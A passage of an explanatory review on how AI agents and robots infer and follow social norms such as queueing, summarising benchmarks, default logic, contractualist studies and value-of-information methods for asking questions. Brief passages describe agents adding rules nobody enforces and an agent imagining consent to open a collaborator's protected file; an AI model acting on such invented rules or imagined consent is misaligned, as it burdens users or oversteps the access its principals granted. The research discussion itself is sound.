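- Infer + Edit describes the rule that the group seems to follow, then applies it.
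- Contrastive also looks at the newcomer's failed messages and searches for what distinguishes them from the successful ones.
- Theory of Mind goes further and estimates what each member believes about the norm.

Direct Edit did best, following the norm 61% of the time on average. The component's underlying model mattered at least as much as its design. Components using Gemma 4 31B followed the norm 69% of the time, compared with 36% for Qwen3 8B and 35% for GPT-5 Nano. Norms that required an exact word count were followed only 17% of the time, compared with 61% for norms that required one added symbol or phrase, but poor counting may explain this gap as much as poor inference does.

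The researchers then gave individual group members habits that nobody enforced, such as always including a star. The better a newcomer followed the norm, the more of these habits it copied, and many newcomers copied the habits more often than they followed the norm. Components that compared successful messages with failed ones copied the habits somewhat less but still made mistakes. In one run where the norm was to include a star, the Contrastive component inferred that every response had to include the made-up word "velmish".

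Some of this copying is unsurprising, because the instructions for Direct Edit ask it to make the message "consistent with the communication patterns" in the transcripts. Copying everything is also a sensible strategy when it has no downside. A newcomer that includes the star, the tick and the made-up word will always get an answer, but one that drops them one at a time to find out which matters will sometimes get none.

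Wynn and colleagues therefore limited the newcomer to 200 words, told it about the limit, and gave group members wordy habits, such as opening with a sonnet or setting out at least twelve numbered steps. An agent that could tell norms from habits would have skipped these habits. Instead, accuracy and norm-following both fell steeply for nearly every combination of design and model, and by more than half with Gemma 4 31B. Wynn and colleagues conclude that the models imitate indiscriminately. That is the most likely explanation, but the drop is only indirect evidence of copying, because transcripts full of sonnets may also have made a single required symbol harder to find.

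### Over-imitation in children

Children do something similar, which psychologists call over-imitation. A child who watches an adult tap a box with a stick before opening it will often tap the box too, although the tapping does nothing. Ben Kenward and colleagues argued in 2010 that norm learning explains this better than a misunderstanding of how the box works. On their account, children take the tap to be part of how one is supposed to open the box.

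On that account, over-imitation is a reasonable response to uncertainty, because a newcomer who copies a pointless habit usually looks a little odd, while one who omits a required step may offend people. Children also copy selectively. Wynn and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Stefanie Keupp and colleagues, in which preschoolers copied fewer irrelevant actions when copying meant a material loss, and contrast this with the models, which did not seem to become more selective when copying used up their words.

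The contrast is suggestive, but the children and the models did different tasks. Preschoolers can see how much effort an unnecessary action takes, while the models had to plan around a word limit as they rewrote a message. Small models are bad at keeping to limits even without distractions, and in the main experiments, newcomers met a norm of staying under 30 words only about 15% of the time.

### Why NormGym found less imitation

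Li and colleagues also tested for imitation and found little. They took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave every background agent an extra habit that nobody enforced. Depending on the norm, the agents either all left by the same door or paused after every step. GPT-5.6 Sol still scored 100% on six of the eight norms and never named the habit as the norm. It did worse on the other two, which forbade a particular door. For one of these, it inferred rules about queueing and right of way from the pauses and missed the rule about the door.

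Wynn and colleagues counted how often the newcomer copied a habit, while Li and colleagues checked whether the habit stopped the newcomer from following the norm. A newcomer that copied the pauses would lose a few points for the extra steps, but could still get full marks for joint success if it finished within 100 steps. NormGym's result therefore shows that a habit seldom stopped the model from following a norm it could already learn, but the model may still have copied the habit.

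The test was also easier in several ways. GPT-5.6 Sol had already mastered all eight norms, and none of them concerned queues. A red cross appears immediately after a particular move, whereas "No response" applies to a whole message and could be about any word in it. Pausing slows the newcomer down, while adding a star to a message takes almost no effort, so the model had more reason to drop the habit in NormGym.

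GPT-5.6 Sol is also far stronger than the models in *Reading the Room*, which probably helped. But more capable models don't necessarily over-imitate less. In *Reading the Room*, the newcomers that followed the norm best copied the most habits, and in NormGym the highest scorer added the most unnecessary rules. Someone would have to run both tests on the same models to find out how much ability matters. Until then, it seems safest to assume that a strong model in an unfamiliar group will usually find the norm and add a few rules of its own.

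An agent that treats everything people do as compulsory can end up following extra rules. These may be harmless in the café, where a robot that always waits on the left because the last three customers did will still get its coffee. But an assistant that copies the passengers on the train in this way might never make the call.

### Backing down after a mistake

An agent that has just offended people needs to notice and change course. *SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026) tests this in simulated group chats of up to eight turns. The agent joins three or four members, all played by Gemini 3 Flash, who follow a hidden norm and show disapproval if the newcomer breaks it. They may react with a disapproving emoji, ignore the message, make an indirect remark, say openly what was wrong, change the subject, or mockingly imitate the message.

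Because the 14 norms are familiar, models could pass by relying on prior knowledge. To prevent this, the researchers arranged the norms in opposing pairs. For instance, one group answers bad news with dark jokes and another with sympathy, so a model that always behaves the same way will suit one group and offend the other.

Each of six models took part in 1,000 chats. The table gives two measures. A model made a repair if it apologised, retracted, changed its tone or otherwise backed down within three turns of a sanction. The correlation compares how many times the model had seen others follow the norm before its first mistake with the share of its later actions that also broke the norm. A negative correlation means that models that had seen more examples tended to make fewer later mistakes.

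| | Repaired after a sanction | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.3% | −0.334 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.7% | −0.243 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 71.9% | −0.045 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.7% | −0.035 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 62.3% | −0.020 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 57.6% | 0.007 |

The correlations are better evidence of learning than the high repair rates, because an apology counts as a repair, and chat assistants apologise readily and can do so without knowing what they did wrong. Only the first two correlations are distinguishable from zero. These two could be partly an artefact, because a model tends to make its first mistake late when the norm suits its usual manner. Such a chat would contain many examples and few later mistakes even if the model learned nothing. But the same bias should have affected the other four models, and they show no correlation.

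Models repaired most often after an open complaint (80.4%) and least often after mocking imitation (61.4%). This fits the idea that they sometimes take irony at face value. But the members delivered the intended type of sanction in only about 72% of the chats where the newcomer broke the norm, so the true difference between types could be larger or smaller.

In some chats, the models' habits influenced their behavior more than anything the group did. Compliance averaged 99.3% across models when the group used informal address and 64.3% when it used formal address. Models were also better at writing a full reply than at responding with just an emoji. A group that prefers titles and surnames may have to correct an assistant with these habits repeatedly.

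In these chats, silence may itself be a sanction when a message would normally get a reply, whereas silence after someone jumps the queue should make the robot question whether a norm exists. Jacniacki and Bilski count a lack of reply as a sanction, and *Reading the Room* uses a refusal to engage as its only penalty. An agent has to know what response its action would ordinarily receive before it can tell whether people are withholding it.

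NormGym and SCENE also punish violations far more reliably than people do. NormGym marks every violation, and the members in SCENE reacted in over 99% of the chats where the newcomer broke the norm. In groups like these, an agent could safely treat the absence of a sanction as permission. In Milgram's queues, the same agent would meet no objection about half the times it pushed in, and could wrongly conclude that nobody minded.

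## When a norm gives way

The queue norm includes its exceptions, so an agent that has learned only "wait in line" has learned only part of it. Café customers know that somebody who comes back for a missing lid can go straight to the counter, but somebody who comes back for a cake has to wait. A robot that doesn't know this will stand behind five people to ask for a lid. It will also misinterpret what other people do. In the café calculation, a single arrival who walked to the front more than halved the robot's confidence in the queue norm. If that person only wanted a lid, the robot's confidence should hardly have changed.

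### Rules that hold by default

Classical logic handles exceptions badly because it is monotonic, meaning that a new premise never removes a conclusion. "Everyone who arrives waits" and "the robot has arrived" together imply that the robot waits, whatever else the robot learns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) describes a family of logics for defeasible inference, in which people draw tentative conclusions that they may retract when they learn more.

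Raymond Reiter's default logic, published in 1980, belongs to this family. It adds rules of this form:

$$\frac{A : B}{C}$$

Under a default rule, an agent that knows A may conclude C if B is consistent with everything else it accepts. The computer scientist Antoniou gives an example from German law. By default, the state expels a foreigner who has committed a crime, but another rule exempts political refugees. Once an official learns that the person is a political refugee, expulsion is no longer consistent with what the official knows, so the default no longer applies.

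The queue norm and two of its exceptions can take the same form:

$$d_1: \frac{\text{Line} : \text{Wait}}{\text{Wait}} \qquad d_2: \frac{\text{Lid} : \neg\text{Wait}}{\neg\text{Wait}} \qquad d_3: \frac{\text{Faint} : \neg\text{Wait}}{\neg\text{Wait}}$$

"Line" means people are queueing at the counter. "Lid" means the newcomer has already been through the line and something is missing from the order. "Faint" means the newcomer feels faint and needs water. The symbol ¬ means "not".

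When the robot returns for a lid, $d_1$ and $d_2$ conflict. Reiter's basic logic then allows two consistent sets of conclusions, one in which the robot waits and one in which it doesn't, and provides no way to choose between them. Adding the priorities $d_1 < d_2$ and $d_1 < d_3$ resolves the conflict by making both exceptions outrank the general rule, $d_1$.

| What the robot knows | Defaults in play | Conclusion |
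|---|---|---|
| There is a line | $d_1$ | Wait |
| There is a line, and the robot's lid is missing | $d_1$, $d_2$ | Go to the counter ("wait" withdrawn) |
| The same, but the robot also wants to buy a cake | $d_1$, $d_2$, $d_4$ | Wait ("go to the counter" withdrawn) |

The last row needs another default, $d_4$, under which anyone making a new purchase waits. Here $d_2 < d_4$, so an exception can have its own exceptions.

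The philosopher John Horty turned prioritised defaults into a theory of reasons. According to a review of his book *Reasons as Defaults* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, an agent's reasons are the premises of the defaults it uses, and a stronger default overrides a weaker one. Horty's earlier paper of the same title (2007) also covers undercutting, where a new fact removes a reason instead of outweighing it. The missing lid outweighs the queue, but if the robot learns that the five people are waiting for the toilet, their line gives it no reason to wait. The difference also affects what good manners require. The robot should probably explain itself and be quick if it passes people who were there first, but it owes nobody an explanation for passing the toilet queue.

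Default logic shows how to withdraw a conclusion, but someone still has to supply and rank the exceptions. People can judge exceptions they have never encountered, so they presumably don't work from a finished list.

### When people accept cutting in line

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, asked people about 25 reasons for cutting in line at a deli, a bathroom or an airport security check. They kept the answers of 301 participants who passed an attention check. Each participant read the scenarios for one place and answered yes or no to whether the person could skip the line. Participants also rated how the cutting would affect the person doing it, the first, middle and last people in line, and everyone in line together. Finally, they answered how things would go if everyone in that situation cut in.

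Opinion was divided to different degrees across the scenarios. The extremes in each place were:

| Place | Most accepted | Least accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Deli | A diabetic urgently needs sugar | A customer wants a sandwich |
| Bathroom | Someone is about to vomit | Someone needs the toilet |
| Airport | The flight leaves in 20 minutes | The flight leaves in three hours |

A flat ban on cutting in line would put all six people at the bottom. A subtler rule, which lets people cut only if they don't want the main service, also fails because all six want it.

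Awad and colleagues distinguish three kinds of reasoning that could produce such judgements. People may follow the rule. They may weigh outcomes, comparing what the person gains with what the others lose. Or they may ask what would happen if everyone felt at liberty to do the same, which psychologists call universalisation. (The question is about feeling at liberty because some acceptable choices, such as becoming a dentist, would be harmful if everyone actually made them.) Universalisation is a rough test of whether people could agree to an exception, because it shows whether someone is claiming a privilege that others could not share.

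Of all the ratings, the answer to the universalisation question correlated most strongly with whether people accepted the line-cutting. Ratings of how much the line-cutter gained had no detectable effect.

The researchers then built a network that predicts each person's yes or no from the place, the reason and that person's own ratings. In a 2025 abstract with the same title, Awad, Levine and colleagues report an accuracy of 78.7% for the best version. XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method, also reached 78.7%, and a single support vector machine reached 71.2%. The published scores imply that about 42% of the answers were "yes", so a program that always answered "no" would be right about 58% of the time. The network clearly does better than that, but because XGBoost does equally well, the network's accuracy is no evidence that people reason the way it does.

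### What if everyone did that?

In *When it is not out of line to get out of line*, Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) distinguished universalisation from outcomes by calculating both. They made 39 short videos in which eight characters queue for water and one leaves the line to fetch it directly. Forty-nine people rated how acceptable it was to leave the line.

For each map, the researchers simulated all eight characters taking the shortest route to the water and getting in each other's way. On some maps everyone got water sooner, and on others they jammed. The researchers also measured the actual effect of only one character leaving the line, including how much time the group saved overall and how many places others lost.

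On one map, a narrow path leads to a single well, and a character sneaks onto it ahead of the others. The group finishes slightly sooner and hardly anyone is worse off, yet people judged the move wrong. The path would have jammed if everyone had done it.

A model with all five measures matched the average ratings closely, with a correlation of 0.891. The correlation fell when the researchers removed any one of them:

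| Measure removed | Correlation |
|---|---|
| None | 0.891 |
| Places lost by others | 0.830 |
| Universalisation | 0.839 |
| Combined welfare | 0.854 |
| Inequality in finishing times | 0.872 |
| Time lost by others | 0.877 |

The drops are small partly because the measures overlap. With five predictors and only 39 maps, the fit also somewhat overstates the model's accuracy. Still, universalisation adds information that the outcomes don't contain. Participants differed considerably, and universalisation helped predict the judgements of 64% of them. No participant rejected every departure from the line.

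Nearly all these participants grew up in the United States. *How universal is universalization?* points out that all the evidence had come from English-speaking US residents, so an agent should be wary of assuming that people everywhere grant exceptions this way.

### An exception people could agree to

Universalisation doesn't explain why anyone would let an intruder in at a cost to themselves. One answer is that they may need the same favour later. White, Bhui and colleagues (2024), in *Moral flexibility in applying queuing norms can be explained by contractualist principles*, take a condition from earlier work on queues by Allon and Hanany. Self-interested people can sustain a practice of letting urgent cases through if:

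$$\frac{\delta}{1-\delta} \ge \frac{c_L}{c_H - c_L} \cdot \frac{1}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}$$

Here $c_H$ is the cost of waiting for someone in urgent need, $c_L$ is the cost for everyone else, and α is the share of people in urgent need. The discount factor δ is the weight people give to the next occasion relative to this one. The formula assumes that the urgent person takes as long to serve as anyone else. Some illustrative values show how it behaves:

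| Share in urgent need | Their cost of waiting | Smallest δ that works |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 times the ordinary cost | 0.50 |
| 5% | 5 times the ordinary cost | 0.84 |
| 50% | 1.2 times the ordinary cost | 0.95 |

The practice is hard to sustain if the need is only slightly greater than everyone else's or so rare that few people expect to benefit.

White and colleagues tested this with stories about children queueing for a classroom snack. They compared it with a simpler idea, that a queue exists to give the reward to whoever has waited for it. On that view, a child who has waited and received a bag of half-crushed cookies can go back to the front, because she has already done the waiting for a full snack and got only half of one.

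In the first study, with 48 participants, the simpler idea fitted better than the game-theoretic condition, and a model combining both fitted best. Their scores on the Bayesian information criterion, where lower is better, were −12.5, 0.9 and −21.2 respectively. The second study, with 200 participants, found that people were also sensitive to how much of the burden a child had borne and how much of the reward she had received. People seem to use a simple rule about the queue's purpose together with something like a judgement of what everyone would accept.

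That combination is the central idea of resource-rational contractualism. Contractualism is the view that the right action is one that the affected parties would agree to under fair conditions. Working out such an agreement takes time and information, so Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose that an agent should approximate it with the cheapest method that is accurate enough. They write the choice of method as:

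$$\max_{m \in M}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\prod_{i=1}^{N} \Delta u_i(x_m) - C(m, x_m)\right]$$

M is the set of available methods, such as following a rule, universalising or simulating a negotiation. Method m produces the arrangement $x_m$, and person i gains $\Delta u_i(x_m)$ from it compared with no cooperation. C is the burden of using the method, including computation and the trouble of asking people. The café robot can rely on a stored exception to fetch a lid. If someone collapses outside and a stranger asks the robot to get water, a few extra seconds of thought are probably worth it.

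The formula can mislead when applied to a queue. The people behind a queue-jumper lose time, so their gains are negative, and multiplying two negative gains gives a positive number. The formula therefore works only for comparing arrangements that leave nobody worse off than they would be without an agreement. A single act of queue-jumping fails that test, but a standing practice of letting diabetics through might pass it, because anyone could need it one day.

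Sydney Levine is an author of all these studies, and the experiments use similar materials, so they are less independent than their number suggests.

### How well language models judge exceptions

*When to Make Exceptions* (2022) turned this research into a test for language models, MoralExceptQA. Its queue cases came from a study of 403 people and were set in a deli, a bathroom, an airport and a classroom. They varied how long the line-cutter would delay the others, how badly off the person would be without cutting, and whether cutting defeated the purpose of the line. *Reading Books is Great, But Not if You Are Driving!* (2023) introduced NormLens, in which a picture shows the fact that changes the verdict. Even the best models of the time struggled to match the judgements of its human annotators, who were in Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States.

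Levine and colleagues tested four newer models, including OpenAI's o4-mini, on 240 cases that an AI agent might face. In one, the agent has to decide whether to open a research collaborator's protected file when the collaborator can't be reached. In the 120 easy cases, breaking the rule would slightly benefit the rule-breaker and no one else. In the 120 hard cases, it would benefit everyone involved, including the person the rule protects.

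The models were almost perfect on the easy cases with every prompt. On the hard cases, they did badly when told to reason from rules and almost perfectly when told to simulate a negotiation, though simulating a negotiation took the most text. When told to choose between the two methods, they achieved good accuracy with a moderate amount of text. With no guidance, they were reasonably accurate overall but noticeably weaker on the hard cases.

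The near-perfect score for simulated negotiation is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers wrote the correct answers by asking what such a negotiation would produce. A model could also score well by simply breaking the rule whenever the benefit is large and shared. The test therefore can't show whether a model would imagine consent that the collaborator would never give. That mistake matters more in practice than excessive caution, since an agent trying to finish its task can nearly always find a reason why nobody would mind.

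### Who can set a norm aside

Actual consent is a safer basis for setting a norm aside than imagined consent, provided it comes from the people the norm protects. Levine and colleagues describe a town that bans noise after 10 pm, where every affected neighbour has agreed to a late New Year's Eve party. The ban exists to protect those neighbours, so their agreement justifies an exception.

Consent is harder for the café robot to get, because it would need the agreement of everyone it delays. If the woman at the front lets it in ahead of her, each person behind her also loses a minute, and she can't agree to that for them. Bicchieri's students objected on these grounds to the man who paid his way into the cinema queue. In the corridor, the oncoming person can wave the robot through, because nobody else has a claim. On the train, the traveller's assistant would need the agreement of everyone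 within earshot, which it can't infer from one friendly nod.

Someone in charge of a place can set aside the norms that organise it. If a barista calls the robot forward, it can go ahead of the people in line, although they may still resent it. Her authority over the counter doesn't extend to a customer's messages, so she can't give the robot permission to read them.

Users can waive norms that protect only themselves. A traveller, for example, can let the assistant read a private booking aloud, but can't consent to the noise on behalf of the other passengers. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out more generally in *Full-Stack Alignment* that a system perfectly aligned with its operator's intentions can still produce bad outcomes for others. Levine and colleagues want personal agents to be "reasonably steerable", which rules out causing severe or permanent harm to others or stopping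 other people's agents from reaching their goals. Cutting in line is much too minor to count as severe or permanent harm, but it is still objectionable because the other customers wouldn't accept it.

### Does a hurry count?

Suppose the user tells the robot to get the coffee as fast as possible. Weighing outcomes doesn't clearly rule out jumping the queue. If five people are waiting and each order takes a minute, jumping the queue saves the user five minutes and delays five people by one minute each. The totals are equal, so if the user's time were worth slightly more than the others', there would be a case for doing it.

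The other tests are less favourable. Nearly everyone in a queue would like to be served sooner, so if that were enough to justify pushing in, everyone could do it and there would be no queue. Under White and colleagues' condition, $c_H$ would barely exceed $c_L$, and no realistic amount of patience would sustain the practice. The user would also get the reward without bearing the burden. In the study by Awad and colleagues, the line-cutter's own gain had no detectable effect on people's judgements, perhaps because everyone who cuts in line gains time.

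But a deadline can justify an exception when missing it would be serious and the others in line don't face the same one. The two airport passengers in the earlier table differ only in when their flights leave, and people treated them very differently. Even then, the user's instruction only gives the robot a fact that the people in line might accept as an excuse, and doesn't itself create the exception.

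The robot can therefore tell them the fact and let them decide. White and colleagues cite field experiments in which intruders who gave an adequate justification were more likely to get in. If there is no such fact, the robot should wait and tell the user how long the line is, since the user may prefer to order ahead or go without. "Acting while unsure which norm holds" covers what the robot should do when it can't tell whether there is a queue.

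### When the local norm is unjust

An agent that learns from compliance and disapproval will learn an unjust norm as readily as a fair one. Suppose the staff of a café serve one ethnic group first. The other customers wait without protest, and anyone who does complain gets a cold stare. Every method covered so far would lead the robot to conclude that a norm is in force.

One reply is that knowing a norm is different from endorsing it. The robot can hold a normative expectation while disagreeing with the people it concerns. Even to refuse sensibly, it needs that expectation to predict who will be angry and with whom. Oldenburg and Tan's model has separate terms for knowing and endorsing, so an agent can be 99% sure that a norm exists, $P_i(\nu \mid h) = 0.99$, and still attach no cost to breaking it, $C_i(\nu) = 0$.

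The reply is sound, but it only helps if designers keep the two separate. An agent trained only to avoid disapproval would serve the favoured group first, because nobody with power would object. Something other than disapproval has to determine how bad it is to break a norm. Edelman and colleagues draw on the contractualist idea that good norms are those people can justify to each other, and the customers who wait longest have no reason to accept this one.

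Levine and colleagues' formula gives weaker protection than this idea suggests. It measures each person's gain against what they would get without cooperation. If one group controls the only café, the others gain something even by being served last, so a bargain measured from that baseline tends to favour the stronger side.

The robot has good reasons to comply. A newcomer can easily misread what it sees, since the people who go first may have ordered ahead or be nurses on a short break. A robot that overruled every norm it couldn't justify would also impose its designer's views on each community it entered. And if it openly defies the staff, they may punish the customers it meant to help.

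The case for refusing is stronger once the robot is confident about what is going on. Many countries outlaw this kind of discrimination, so the robot may be able to appeal to a written rule. The same software running in thousands of cafés could also strengthen people's expectation that others will follow the norm if it goes along, or weaken that expectation if it declines.

The robot could also leave and tell its user why. It would then take no part in the practice and impose nothing on anyone, but the practice would continue and the user would get no coffee. Leaving is also a poor option if the only pharmacy in town has the same norm.

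The best response depends largely on the robot's role. A robot behind the counter would itself be discriminating, so it should refuse. A robot customer whose user belongs to the favoured group can let earlier arrivals go first, which adds a few minutes to the wait. If the user belongs to the group that staff serve last, the robot should tell the user what it has seen and let them choose between waiting, complaining and going elsewhere, because the user will bear the consequences.

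## Acting while unsure which norm holds

A robot that assigns the queue norm a probability of 0.37 still has to decide how to get the coffee. It can go straight to the counter, join the back of the line just in case, watch a little longer or ask somebody. The choice depends on the probability, which the robot gets by watching people ("Inferring a norm from what people do"), and on how bad each mistake would be. At 0.37 there is probably no queue, but walking to the front would still be too risky.

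### The decision in numbers

Suppose that violating the norm costs 10, waiting in line costs 1 and asking costs 0.5. The figures are illustrative. After asking, the robot acts correctly, so it pays the extra 1 for waiting only if there turns out to be a queue. If p is the probability that the norm holds, the expected costs are:

$$\text{go ahead} = 10p \qquad \text{wait} = 1 \qquad \text{ask} = 0.5 + p$$

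Going ahead is better than asking when 10p < 0.5 + p, which means p is below 0.5/9, or about 0.06. Waiting is better than asking when 1 < 0.5 + p, which means p is above 0.5. Between the two thresholds, the robot should ask.

| | p = 0.37 | p = 0.91 |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 3.70 | 9.10 |
| Wait in line | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ask | 0.87 | 1.41 |

At 0.37 the robot should ask, though waiting is nearly as good. At 0.91 it should join the back without bothering anyone. (A known exception, such as a missing lid, lowers the probability that the norm applies to the robot at all.)

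More generally, if a violation costs V, waiting costs w and a question costs q, the robot should go ahead below q/(V − w) and comply above 1 − q/w. A costlier question squeezes the range from both ends:

| Cost of asking | Go ahead below | Comply above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

When p is 0.37, asking is worthwhile only if its penalty is below 0.63. If the penalty is 0.9 or more, asking is never worthwhile, and the robot should wait whenever p exceeds 0.1. The penalty depends on how the agent asks. If the traveller's assistant asks the whole carriage aloud whether anyone minds a call, it has already broken the silence, but it can show a message on the traveller's screen without disturbing anyone.

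Doctors face a similar choice between treating a patient, withholding treatment and ordering a test. De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, describe the standard method, which Pauker and Kassirer introduced. Under this method, a test is worth doing only if its result could change the decision. The method also accounts for the chance that a test result is wrong.

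The person the robot asks may also be wrong. If that person is right nine times out of ten, the expected loss from asking becomes 0.6 + 1.8p, and the range of p in which the robot should ask shrinks to between 0.07 and 0.22. At p = 0.37, the robot should wait rather than ask. This matters if the only person it can ask is a user across town who can't see the line.

The weakest part of the calculation is the estimate of how bad each outcome would be. De Rooij and colleagues report that calculations favor treating one form of tuberculosis once its probability reaches about 2–3%, while most doctors say they would not treat below 20–50%, possibly because they count harm they cause by treating as worse than harm they allow by not treating. A designer who picks 10, 1 and 0.5 by intuition could be just as far off.

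### Watching a little longer

The robot could also watch one more customer before acting. Using the probabilities from the earlier café calculation, there is a 0.45 chance that the customer goes to the back, which would raise the robot's estimate from 0.37 to 0.79, and a 0.55 chance that the customer goes to the front, which would lower it to 0.03. The robot would wait in the first case and go ahead in the second. Its expected loss is 0.63, compared with 0.87 for asking now, so watching is better if the delay adds a loss of less than about 0.24.

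That condition is doubtful when nobody else comes in for ten minutes. But the robot can watch from the back of the line. If it learns that the people are waiting for the toilet, it can leave having lost a minute or so, whereas it can't undo pushing in. The traveller's assistant can similarly delay the call until the next station and listen to how other passengers behave.

Checking the surroundings also takes resources. *AURA* (2026) describes a language-model agent that decides which facts about its surroundings are worth checking. On 50 factual questions, the agent averaged 1.4 checks per question. A method that always ran a fixed set of checks was more accurate but cost eight times as much.

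### Fixed thresholds and sampling

An agent considering dozens of possible norms can't easily weigh every combination of them. Oldenburg and Tan therefore gave their orchard agents two simpler rules. Under thresholding, an agent complies with any norm whose probability exceeds a fixed level. Under sampling, it draws a set of norms at random according to their probabilities, follows that set for ten steps, then draws again.

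Thresholding is predictable and suits norms that are harmful to break, provided the threshold fits the losses involved. If the café robot can't ask anyone, the right threshold is 1/10, the loss from waiting divided by the loss from a violation. With the orchard's threshold of 0.95, the robot would push in even at a 0.91 probability that the norm holds, for an expected loss of 9.1 instead of 1. A norm whose violation caused a loss of only 2 would need a different threshold, 0.5.

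Sampling does badly in the café. At 0.37, the robot would go to the counter 63% of the time, and its expected loss would be 2.7. Sampling does better when violations do little harm, the agent is very unsure, and it will face the same situation many times. A robot that works in the café every day could find out whether customers like to be greeted by greeting some and not others, whereas a robot with a fixed threshold might never try the alternative.

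Sampling is also bad for duties that take time. In the orchard, an agent dropped a duty halfway through if it drew a new set that left the duty out, which may be one reason the group forgot its obligations. If an agent is 90% sure of a duty that takes 30 steps, it keeps the duty through all three draws only 73% of the time. A café robot using this method might carry a cup halfway to the rack and then leave it on a table. It would do better to keep each sample until it has finished the duty.

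Fixed thresholds for asking have the same weakness as fixed thresholds for complying. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, tested this with a guessing game in which a model asks yes/no questions to identify an animal, worth 1 point, or a patient's disease, worth 10. Their own method asks a question only if the expected improvement in the final decision exceeds the cost of asking. They compared it with the best simple rule they could find for each cost. These are some of the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash:

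| Cost per question | Best simple rule | Score of that rule | Score of their method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Ask until 90% confident | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.05 | Always ask five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | Ask until 50% confident | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | Never ask | 0 | −0.96 |

The best simple rule changes with the penalty for asking a question, so a designer would have to keep retuning it. The calculated method needs no retuning, but it did worse than the best simple rule when the penalty was high. At a penalty of 0.20, it kept asking questions even though the penalty outweighed the benefit.

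### A robot that learns by asking

In *What am I allowed to do here?* (Ayub and Wagner, 2020), the humanoid robot Pepper learned norms by asking a person questions. The researchers drove it to ten places on a university campus, two each of bathrooms, classrooms, libraries, offices and kitchens. Pepper looked around and guessed what kind of place it was in, and the experimenter gave it the correct label. It then asked up to three randomly chosen yes/no questions about which of six actions were permitted there, such as talking loudly, talking quietly or walking. The experimenter typed the answers.

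Pepper stored each answer as an interval from Dempster–Shafer theory, which represents uncertainty with two numbers. The lower number is how strongly the evidence supports a claim, and the upper number is how plausible the claim remains given the evidence against it. A "yes" gave [1, 1] and a "no" gave [0, 0]. The experimenter said that talking quietly was not permitted in the first library but was permitted in the second, so the interval widened from [0, 0] to [0, 0.5].

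In principle, an interval can distinguish complete ignorance, written [0, 1], from conflicting evidence, which a single probability of 0.5 can't. Pepper made little use of this because it treated one answer as certainty. It asked at most 30 questions, so the published intervals are possible only if it repeated exactly six of them in a second place of the same kind and got the opposite answer every time. The other 18 entries, all recorded as certain, are each based on one answer. Six combinations of place and action remained blank.

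Ayub and Wagner left how to act on these intervals to future work. One possible approach is to apply the café thresholds. If the interval for "talking is permitted" is [0, 0.5], the probability of a norm against talking is at least 0.5, so the robot should keep quiet. If the interval is [0.5, 1], that probability is between 0 and 0.5, and under the same assumptions the robot should usually ask again.

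### When language-model agents should ask, and when they do

A common method is for the agent to ask whenever it is uncertain enough. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes a robot that asks when its uncertainty about a person's goal outweighs the disruption of asking. The robot measures uncertainty by entropy, which is highest when all the possibilities are equally likely. This rule would give the café robot the wrong priorities in the queue. It is more uncertain at 0.6 than at 0.1, but asking at 0.6 loses 0.1 compared with simply waiting, while asking at 0.1 saves 0.4.

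*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) proposes REVOIR, a method that compares the value of asking the user a question with the value of acting now. A language model lists what the user might want and weights each possibility. It then simulates possible answers to a question and estimates how much better the agent could act after hearing one. The agent asks only if the improvement outweighs the burden of asking.

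The researchers tested REVOIR on simulated cooking tasks, with simulated users who had hidden preferences such as using non-dairy milk. Given other users' preferences as examples, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the hidden preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. It also scored about 6 points higher than an agent that always asked, but the examples seem to account for that lead. Without them, REVOIR only matched that agent, though with an eleventh of the questions.

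REVOIR also allows for the chance that the user will correct a mistake. In a question-answering test where users could do so, it asked fewer questions and relied on corrections. This can work for norms as well. Suppose someone reliably called the café robot back before it was served, and the penalty for the mistake, including the wait afterwards, was only 1.5. With a 0.37 chance of a mistake, going ahead would carry an expected penalty of 0.56, less than the penalty for asking. But users correct mistakes because they want the right result. Strangers in a queue may say nothing, as in many of Milgram's queues, and by the time they could object, they have already lost their place.

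When an agent gets missing information also matters. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed information from office and software tasks and supplied it at different points. In one set of tasks, clarifying the goal 10% of the way through raised the success rate from 0.40 to 0.78, while clarifying it 70% of the way through had no effect. They also tested missing rules, which are closer to norms, in code repair. The success rate was 0.81 when the rule came early, 0.68 when it came near the end and 0.56 when it never came. Late information probably still helped because code can be rewritten. It helps less when an action can't be undone, as when a robot learns about a queue only once it has reached the counter.

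Models in that study could choose whether to ask questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash never. When the first two did ask, their first question came about halfway through on average.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) penalises agents both for failing to ask about gaps in a task and for asking irrelevant questions. Each of its 300 programming and database tasks has three to five gaps that the agent discovers only as it works. The score combines the share of gaps an agent asks about with the share of its questions that are relevant. An agent that covers 80% of the gaps by asking 50 questions, of which 8% are relevant, scores only 14.5%.

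On the database tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex asked about 14% of the gaps. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked about 59%, but only 36% of its questions were relevant. Claude Opus 4.6 did best but solved only 39% of the tasks, compared with 91% when it had all the information from the start. These models now have successors, so the scores may be out of date. Training a smaller model on the combined score improved its questions and its results.

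### Requirements that users leave unsaid

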